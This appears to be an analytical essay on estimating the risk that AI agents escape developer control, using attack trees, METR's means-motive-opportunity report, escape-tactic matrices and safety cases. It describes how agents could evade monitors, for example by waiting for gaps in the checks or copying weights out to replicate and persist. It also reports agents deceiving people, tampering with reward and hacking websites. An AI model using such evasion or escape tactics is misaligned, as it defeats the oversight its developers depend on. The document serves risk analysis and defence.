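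Whether there is a precedent depends on which event is at the root of the tree. Nobody has recorded a catastrophic loss of control, but the intrusion at Hugging Face is a precedent for agents breaking out of one system and into another. That single case shows that such a breakout is possible, but to estimate a rate, an analyst would also need to know how many comparable tests passed without trouble.

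If an event has not happened in *n* comparable years, its yearly probability is likely to be below about 3/*n*. Thirty model-years without a catastrophe would therefore suggest a risk below 10% a year, which is not very reassuring. The calculation also assumes that the next model will be like the previous ones, and the results from the 32-step network show how quickly that assumption can fail.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios about advanced AI and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. In the paper's mathematical model, and under its assumptions, this works better than relying only on past events. The paper describes a similar exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta.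 The scenario specified the street corner, the time and the wind. This exercise is evidence only for the part of the proposal about estimating cost, because insurers were told to assume that the bomb had exploded and didn't have to estimate the chance of an attack.

Tests of propensity are the weakest of the three sources. Ozer and colleagues cite an experiment in which models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. They also cite a later one in which a model that had learned to exploit its coding tests attempted sabotage 12% of the time. The two experiments involved different behaviours and conditions, and researchers had set up both situations deliberately. An analyst who used these figures for M would get a G of about 1 in 20,000 from the first and 1 in 225 from the second.

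M is the chance that a model pursues G at some point during a year of use, but both experiments measured a rate per trial, so neither figure can be used directly as M. A model that misbehaves in 0.14% of trials has a 75% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 similar, independent trials. To convert a per-trial rate into M, the analyst needs to know how often ordinary work puts the model in a similar situation, and there is little public evidence on that.

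So the objection is strong against a single probability for catastrophic loss of control, such as the bow-tie study's 12.8%, but weaker for a narrow root within one company. The developer can measure some of the inputs, such as how often monitoring misses planted misbehaviour. It can also leave M out by assuming that the agent will try, which makes the result conditional on that assumption.

### Asking about steps or about the outcome

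Critics of SaferAI's approach have suggested skipping the steps. They would show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it is likely to do in a year. The experts could then consider effects that a product of four factors leaves out. For example, criminals may attack more often once attacks become profitable, and companies may spend more on defence once their losses grow. The critics also doubt that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a risk model that somebody else designed hides that disagreement.

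SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. Two people answering a broad question may imagine different attackers and victims, in which case their disagreement is weak evidence about the risk. The steps also show where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know when choosing between safeguards. But the researchers concede that combining the steps may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They have not compared the two approaches and would like to use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

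Older research on estimation gives each side some support. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Donald MacGregor and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The second method improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise often reduced it. MacGregor later advised breaking a problem down only when people can estimate the parts more confidently than the whole.

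The probability of losing control of an AI agent is extreme and uncertain, which favours estimating it in steps. Whether a part is easier to estimate than the whole depends on the leaf. An engineer who has tested the company's monitoring knows more about O1 than about G, but may know less about M than about G. The quantities in those experiments also had known answers and fairly obvious parts, whereas an analyst studying AI agents may have the wrong parts. The sevenfold gap shows how far an estimate built from a plausible list of steps can be from the result of a direct test.

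Experts can answer both kinds of question with little extra effort. With the invented values, the tree gives G a probability of 0.0037. If the people who supplied those values think the overall chance is nearer to 0.02, they should look for the reason for the difference before anyone uses either number. They may have set a leaf too low, missed a route, or treated two steps as independent when the same fact could make both succeed.

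## Missing branches, linked steps and opponents that adapt

An attack tree can give a badly wrong answer even when every leaf has a reasonable value. The analyst may have left out a route, treated connected steps as independent, divided one event into too many steps, or assumed that the attacker will not react to the defences. Psychologists, nuclear engineers and terrorism researchers ran into these problems long before AI agents existed.

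### Missing branches

People are bad at noticing what a tree leaves out. The best-known evidence is a 1978 experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that will not start, with branches for six kinds of problem and a seventh for "all other problems". The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed this way and divide them among the branches. Two more groups saw the same tree with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

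Students who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing branches to "other". On average, they moved only a small part of it:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | – | – |
| Battery, shortened tree | – | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
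| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| **"Other" if students had fully adjusted** | 7.8% | **46.8%** | **61.1%** |

Students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% in the group that wasn't shown the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief.

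The team repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw one without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. The second group assigned 21.5% to "other", although the first group's answers implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. But the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with only 16% for the students, though both groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

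In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This matters more for risk estimates, because it suggests that a missing branch can lower people's estimate of the root as well as distort how they divide it among the branches.

The experiment is limited as evidence about analysts because the students and mechanics read a tree that somebody else had drawn, and the benchmark was other people's estimates rather than breakdown records. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability (people judge by what comes to mind), ambiguity and credibility. If readers trust a tree to be complete, the problem is worst for a manager who receives a finished one, but if the missing causes do not come to mind, the analyst who draws the tree has the same problem.

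Mechanics know most of the reasons why cars fail to start, but analysts may not know most of the ways an AI agent could escape human control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can largely specify failures in advance, which suits nuclear and aerospace engineering better than AI systems working in open-ended environments.

How much a missing branch matters depends on its position in the tree. Suppose the analyst of G, "agents run for 30 days without the developer's knowledge", forgot that an agent might use a customer's machines. If the probability of this is 0.15, adding the branch raises the probability that the agent has computing power from 0.37 to 0.46, and the probability of G from 0.0037 to 0.0046. Suppose the analyst also forgot that employees might start an agent and lose track of it. This route needs no motive and no evasion,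 so it belongs directly under the root. Adding this branch alone, with a probability of only 0.01, would raise the probability of G from 0.0037 to 0.0137, nearly four times as high.

One remedy is for several analysts to draw trees separately before comparing them, so that nobody's tree limits what the others think of. They can also work through known reasons why things get overlooked. Slovic and colleagues list six, including human error, damage that builds up slowly, and a failure to see how a system works as a whole. The designers of early DC-10 airliners made this last mistake when they did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

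The analyst can add an "other" branch, as Barrett and Baum did, but someone has to give it a value. The students gave "other" about a third of the value it should have had, and the mechanics gave it about half. The analyst might therefore double or triple a first guess, though nobody knows whether ratios from a study of cars apply to AI agents.

### Linked steps

A common cause is one fact that makes several steps succeed or fail together. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, that damaged all five emergency systems for cooling a reactor core because their electrical cables ran too close together. Multiplying the five systems' small probabilities of failure would have made this seem practically impossible.

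In the tree for G, monitoring misses the agent with probability 0.20 and human review misses it with probability 0.50. If the two are independent, both miss it with probability 0.10. If human review fails whenever monitoring fails, the probability that both miss it rises to 0.20, and G doubles from 0.0037 to 0.0074. A partial link raises G less, as in the earlier example, where incomplete logs caused only some of the misses and G was about 0.0050.

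Doubling is the worst case here, because the two checks cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. With more checks, the possible error is larger. If three checks each miss one agent in five and fail independently, all three will miss one agent in 125. If the same fact defeats all three, they will miss one in five, which is no better than one check.

A safeguard can create a link between steps. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before. Similarly, reviewers who trust the monitoring software may read less carefully when it raises no alert. Better software would then make review worse in the cases the software misses.

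Links between copies of an agent work differently. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with one opportunity to achieve G and the same leaf values as before. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on what the copies have in common:

| What all the copies share | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of successes when any occur |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.975 | About 4 |
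| Whether they have the motive | 0.10 | 37 |
| The motive, and whether the checks miss them | 0.01 | 370 |
| Every condition | 0.0037 | 1,000 |

If the copies are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.975. But if either all the copies have the motive or all lack it, there is a 90% chance that none will try, so the chance of any success cannot exceed 0.10. The expected number of successes is 3.7 in every row. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence therefore overestimates the chance that anything will happen and underestimates how many agents would be involved if it did.

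Real copies probably fall somewhere between these cases. Their shared training makes a shared motive plausible, but they do different work in different circumstances. One copy may also influence another, as when agents joined a collective attack in 2026.

The remedy is to give the common cause its own leaf, like the one for incomplete logs. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between probabilities. The tools they review include Bayesian networks and copulas (functions that combine separate probability distributions with a chosen degree of dependence). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that large Bayesian networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply reliable values for them. Both tools can handle only the links that somebody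 suspects, just as an engineer can add a leaf for the fire only after thinking of it.

### Long chains

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for US president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

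Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this example to explain what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which he says combines three mistakes. First, people estimate each stage from what they believe now, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened and ask what they would have learned from it. Second, they overlook other possible ways to reach the outcome. Third, they favour middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

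Multiplication is still valid provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, but people may multiply the wrong numbers. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an egregious example, and Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely, and he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

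Avoiding stages altogether is also risky. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977) mentions earlier research finding that people tend to overestimate how likely two things are to happen together when they judge it directly.

A well-known argument about AI provides a harder test. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power. He estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. His argument has six premises:

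| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
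| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith described the number as unstable and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Low values for every premise gave about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. He had anticipated most of the criticism of long chains, warning that it is hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true and that the result may depend on how many premises there are. He also treated the number as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to do so.

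Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thought these precautions were inadequate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was between the two, so Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

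Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, which gave about 5% too. He had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't good evidence against Soares's suspicion. Soares's own numbers are more informative. His estimates for the three premises multiplied to 77%, and his quick estimates for the six multiplied to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his result by eight percentage points even though he was watching for this effect. The much larger gap between 5% and 77% comes mainly from disagreements about AI itself, such as how hard it will be to align and whether people would respond well to early failures.

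Listing alternatives can bias the estimate the other way. If any one of *n* conditions is enough and each is given a probability near 50%, the result tends towards 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 98% for six conditions. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid catastrophe, any of which would be enough, and reaches about 95%. Soares objected that this was no check on the original 5%, because it had the same structure, only inverted. A real check would list conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive.

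In his illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%, which implies a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. If this omitted OR route gives a 30% chance of survival when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival rises to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 ≈ 0.46, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%. An analysis can therefore underestimate the risk by leaving out routes to disaster or overestimate it by leaving out routes to safety.

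Splitting one branch of a tree into two can also make it seem more important, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). An analyst who lists many ways to obtain computing but only one way to catch an agent may therefore overestimate G just because of how the tree is laid out.

Soares's remedy also works for the tree for G. The analyst can write out the chain of steps the developer must complete and compare it with the agent's chain. To discover the agent through monitoring, the developer might need the software to record the activity and raise an alert, and an employee to read the alert and recognise the activity as unauthorised. If each of these four steps has a probability of 0.80, the chance of discovery is 41%, and the chance that monitoring misses the agent is 59%. The original tree used 20% for the chance of a miss. The two numbers cannot both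 be right, and looking for the reason they differ may show that one of the steps is unnecessary or that the original value was too low.

Conditional values also need care. An agent that has already obtained computing in secret has probably got past some checks, so the chance that the remaining checks miss it may be higher than 0.10. If it is 0.30, G triples to 0.0111. Yudkowsky admits that it is difficult to adjust far enough for an event that has not happened. No rule gives the right number of steps, either. Carlsmith replied to Soares that some events do need many things to go right, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. Where one underlying factor connects several premises, he recommends making that factor a premise itself. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns against needless division, because "dogmatic decompositions" may produce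 worse conclusions than direct judgement.

### Opponents that adapt

Unlike a failing missile part, an attacker chooses when and where to attack. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security for neglecting this difference in its assessment of bioterrorism. The department's event trees gave terrorists' decisions fixed probabilities, much like chance events. The committee wanted models of intelligent opponents who observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims.

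The two sources of computing in the tree for G show why this matters. Suppose that an agent can try only one of them. One analyst assumes that agents have fixed habits and use the developer's machines three times in four. Another assumes that the agent knows the chance of success on each route and takes the better one. They would judge the same safeguards differently:

| Safeguards | Success on developer's machines | Success with outside computing | Overall, fixed habits | Overall, best route |
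|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.30 |
| Secure the developer's machines | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| Secure them further | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| Secure them once, then restrict outside computing | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.05 |

After the first improvement, an analyst who assumes the agent has fixed habits would spend more money on the developer's machines, because this appears to halve the remaining risk. If the agent chooses its route, that spending does not reduce the risk, because the agent is already using another route. Restricting outside computing would halve the risk.

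Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the use of probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that terrorism risk analysis was a new field and that no single method was likely to be enough. But Brown and Cox concluded in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that applying conventional methods to terrorism is unjustified in general, because terrorists can gather information and research several options before deciding what to do.

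Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. He suggested that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox argued in their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that this might be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts do not.

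For example, suppose that monitoring has failed on one of a developer's two groups of machines, and the analyst does not know which. The analyst's best estimate is that an agent will choose each group with a probability of 0.50. If the agent can see which group lacks monitoring, it will choose that group every time, so an analyst who treats the choice as random would wrongly conclude that monitoring has an even chance of covering the agent. Assuming that the agent knows corrects this error, but the analyst still cannot predict which group it will choose.

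The criticism applies most strongly to fixed probabilities for an attacker's decisions. Testers can measure the probabilities of what happens after a decision, such as whether an agent that tries to set itself up on outside computers succeeds, so the criticism is weaker there. An analyst can therefore keep probabilities of success in the tree and treat the choice of route separately.

Attacker–defender models represent opponents that adapt. The attacker observes the defender's safeguards and picks the best remaining attack, so the defender chooses the safeguards that leave the attacker's best option as poor as possible. One example is Parnell, Smith and Moxley's model of bioterrorism, listed in GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*. Such models need assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the modeller wrongly assumes that the attacker wants outside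 computing, for instance, the chosen safeguards will protect the wrong thing.

### How far an AI agent fits the model of a rational attacker

Some AI agents would fit the model well. Carlsmith contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A capable agent with goals of its own might resist its developer's efforts to stop it. It might also behave well for a long time after its release, until seizing power seemed worth the risk of detection.

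Such patience would make the calculated value of G too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance at any given moment that both checks would miss the agent. If the agent acts at a random moment, it gets past them one time in ten. If it can recognise gaps and wait for one that lasts long enough, it gets past them almost every time. G then rises from 0.0037 to about 0.037, even though the developer's safeguards have not changed. Tests in which testers tell agents when to attack would not reveal this difference.

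Other agents would fit the assumption of rationality poorly. The agent in the July 2026 incident apparently cheated to complete its task rather than to gain power, and such an agent may take an easy shortcut while ignoring a better route to G. It may also misjudge its surroundings or behave inconsistently between attempts. But a rational attacker might never try if it expected to lose. Assuming rationality therefore makes an agent look more dangerous once it attacks, but not necessarily more likely to attack.

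Existing security methods offer little help in choosing between these descriptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the main frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and do not treat AI systems as attackers themselves. Until better evidence exists, an analyst can calculate the tree for both a careless agent and one that always finds the best route and moment. A safeguard that works against both is better than one that depends on the agent's habits.

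A developer also has an advantage that governments rarely have over terrorists, because it controls much of what its agents can learn. If reviewers read half of all tasks, chosen at random after the agents have finished them, and always recognise an unauthorised action in the tasks they read, an agent cannot know in advance whether an action will escape review. Even if it can find every gap in the monitoring software, it has only a 50% chance of getting one action past the reviewers. G would be about 0.019, half of what it would be if the agent could also predict the reviews. The agent's chance of escaping review would fall further with each additional action it had to hide, provided that it could not find out how the reviewers chose tasks.

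## How AI developers and evaluators model loss of control now

AI developers and outside evaluators mostly analyse loss of control without attack trees. They ask whether an agent has the means, motive and opportunity to escape, list the tactics it might use, write arguments that safeguards are good enough, or watch for warning signs. Few of these methods give probabilities or show how the steps of an escape combine.

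### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, around three terms from criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite safeguards.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out while working. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it which non-public details could appear, and then wrote the public report. In its *Progress Report*, METR summarises the evidence under each heading:

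| Heading | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and the companies' accounts of how they use agents | Agents completed software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
| Motive | Incidents from public reports, the companies and METR's own tests, and the incentives that training creates | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power. |
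| Opportunity | Information about monitoring, experiments on the models' written reasoning, and a trial attack on Anthropic's monitors | Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool it. |

METR assessed motive by placing each incident on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits, and what it did to avoid detection. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. This avoids treating a rate from an artificial test as the chance that an agent will misbehave during real work, but it leaves no number for M, the motive leaf in the tree for G ("agents run for 30 days without the developer's knowledge").

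METR's structure is an AND node with three branches, because an agent needs all three of means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds to M, and opportunity corresponds mostly to O, "nobody finds and stops it". Means covers the skill to obtain computing power and get past the checks.

METR concluded that agents "plausibly" had all three for a small rogue deployment, but verbal estimates of probability are hard to combine. Suppose that "plausible" means a probability of at least 0.3. If the three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.3, their joint probability is 0.027, which few people would call plausible. If the same facts make all three true, the joint probability could be as high as 0.3. METR judged the combination as a whole, so it may have allowed for this dependence, but readers cannot check.

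The trial attack shows that the three branches are not independent. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Models at the time had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for them. The ability to plan the attack without writing anything down would give a model both the means and the opportunity to carry it out.

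METR also considered how well a rogue deployment could withstand different levels of security and monitoring, which is like drawing several trees with increasingly demanding roots. But a single AND node for four companies doesn't show how each one arranges its checks. In the tree for G, that arrangement determines whether O is an AND or an OR node, which changes the result sixfold. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

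The terms of the pilot weaken the evidence somewhat. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

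### Lists of tactics

METR's structure treats the attacker as an insider, and others have adopted the same view. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the US government's definition of insider risk, the misuse of authorised access to do harm, to AI models. Google DeepMind published an "AI Control Roadmap" in June 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company plans its security on the assumption that a capable agent may have its own aims and may try to escape monitoring, which is the case that the tree for G without M covers.

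The roadmap includes a taxonomy called TRAIT&R, which DeepMind modelled closely on ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) lists TRAIT&R's three categories as loss of control, work sabotage and direct harm. A hidden deployment inside the company is an example of loss of control, and copying a model out of the company is an example of direct harm. The two routes in the tree for G therefore begin in different categories but lead to the same root.

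*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a 2026 post by a cybersecurity practitioner, also follows ATT&CK. It covers an agent that tries to replicate itself on computers that nobody monitors. The matrix has six tactics, meaning the agent's aims at different stages, and under each are techniques for achieving it. A technique's capability rating is "full" if agents have completed it from end to end and "partial" if they have done part of it. It is "theoretical" if earlier writers suggested it, and "proposed" if the idea is the practitioner's own. The ratings are distributed like this:

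| Tactic | Techniques | Full | Partial | Theoretical or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: learning about its surroundings and oversight | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Defence evasion: avoiding monitoring and restrictions | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Resource acquisition: obtaining money, computing or help | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Exfiltration: copying itself or data out | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replication: running on new computers | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
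| Persistence: surviving attempts to stop it | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **4** | **15** | **6** |

In the table, agents appear to be better at the early stages than the late ones. But the "partial" rating ranges from techniques that work in simple settings to one that agents have almost never managed, so an analyst could not turn it into a probability. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which testers had often told the agents to attempt the technique. Many of the tests were at least a year old, and the practitioner expects current models to exceed the ratings.

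A matrix does not show which techniques an agent needs together and which are alternatives. An agent that stays on its developer's machines can achieve G without copying itself anywhere, and another route might need two techniques from the same tactic. Multiplying the number of techniques in each tactic (4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 7 = 3,584) therefore does not give the number of routes. The post says in its text that if a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) private, the agent must copy them out before it can replicate elsewhere, but the matrix has no symbol for this dependency.

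The omission affects decisions about safeguards. A developer could block both exfiltration techniques and still be exposed to the inside route. It could also leave several techniques open at little risk if they all depend on one it has blocked. The number of techniques with a safeguard is therefore a poor measure of protection.

Matrices have the advantage over trees of providing a shared vocabulary. Each technique comes with its evidence and possible countermeasures, and other people can add to the list. The matrix also shows that replication and persistence happen largely on machines the developer does not run, so companies that rent out computing power would have to help detect them.

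### Attack trees for agents in use

Some researchers do use attack trees for AI agents. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) describes a method for businesses that have deployed an agent and want to know what could go wrong. The analyst starts with an asset, such as a customer database, and puts harm to it at the root. Below the root, an AND node joins the objectives that an attacker must achieve, and OR nodes join the alternative ways to achieve each one.

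Each leaf has a low, moderate or high likelihood, which depends on the attacker's skill and the existing safeguards. An OR node takes the highest value among its branches and an AND node takes the lowest. The analyst combines the root's likelihood with the severity of the harm to get a score from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in an imagined small business that runs a booking website. In one scenario, a malicious customer emails the business to obtain other customers' records. The attacker has to redirect the agent and get the data out. Both steps were highly likely in the default set-up, so the risk was 9. Isolating the agent's commands from the network closed one outlet, but the risk stayed at 9 because others remained. It fell to 3 only when those had controls too. Redirecting the agent stayed highly likely throughout, because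 reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

Because the outlets are branches of an OR node, the tree shows that the network isolation made no difference to the overall risk. A matrix would have listed the isolation as a safeguard without showing this.

MATRA's simple rules overstate the likelihood at AND nodes and understate it at OR nodes. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but MATRA rates the pair the same as either step. If two independent routes each work half the time, at least one works 75% of the time, but the rating is again the same as for either route alone. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the problem at OR nodes and recommend also looking at all the feasible routes together. One benefit of using the highest and lowest values is that counting a shared leaf twice does not distort the rating.

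MATRA only partly covers misaligned agents. It lists individuals, groups, organisations, states and accidents as possible sources of threat. The closest match is an accident, such as when a developer asks an agent to cancel old unpaid bookings and it cancels the paid ones too. Read-only access to the database prevents this, and would work equally well against a misaligned agent. But an accident has a fixed likelihood, whereas a misaligned agent might look for another route when one is closed.

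An analyst could add the agent itself as a source. The objective of redirecting the agent would then disappear or become M, because nobody would need to do it. In the email scenario the risk would still be 9 by default, because getting the data out was already highly likely. The analyst would need to check the score of 3, since Van hamme and colleagues assumed a customer with little technical skill and the agent may have much more. The analyst would also need new roots, because none of the case study's nine harmful outcomes is that the agent keeps running without its owner's knowledge. Van hamme and colleagues have tested the method only on a single agent, and say it may need extensions to cover several agents working together.

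The same gap exists in other security methods. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classifying threats by type of attack systematically misclassifies those that have no outside adversary. The survey also defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation, so its claim that no test before release can detect one is true by definition. A real misaligned agent might make mistakes during testing.

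### Safety frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

Most large developers have a safety framework that requires them to add safeguards or delay release if a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* objects that such thresholds test for a capability without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. In an attack tree, a threshold corresponds to one leaf, such as "it sets itself up on outside computing", and crossing it triggers the same response however good the monitoring is.

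Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, includes a threshold based on AI systems' use and access as well as their capabilities. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The policy recommends that all developers with such systems make a "strong argument" that the systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The argument might combine limits on access, tests of ability, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

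This kind of argument is called a safety case. It uses structured reasoning and evidence to explain why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic (2025) wrote an early pilot safety case for its model Claude Opus 4. Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) reports that it took six months, required information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages.

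Bowman also reports that the three traditional pillars of such arguments, capability, alignment and control, proved inadequate for current models. These pillars correspond to an agent's means, motive and opportunity. The agent needs all three, so a developer that could rule out one completely would not have to argue about the others. If it can only make each one unlikely, it has to show how three partial arguments combine, which is what an AND node calculates.

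Anthropic published the first Risk Report under its new policy in February 2026 and another in August. The August report also covered "Model 2", an unreleased model that staff used heavily for coding and other work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes its main claims. Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

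risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The total is the sum of the three. This is close to an OR node above three AND nodes, except that the values are words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic rates unknown widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic (2026) introduced Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

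Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this were false. In an attack tree, strong covert capabilities would be a common cause with their own leaf. An analyst could then vary the leaf's probability and see how much the tree's total probability changed, which is hard to do with a chain of verbal claims.

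The report covers eight pathways to catastrophe and claims that these are enough. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a company's handling of eight threats it has thought of is little evidence that it could handle one it has not. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, begun after the events at OpenAI.

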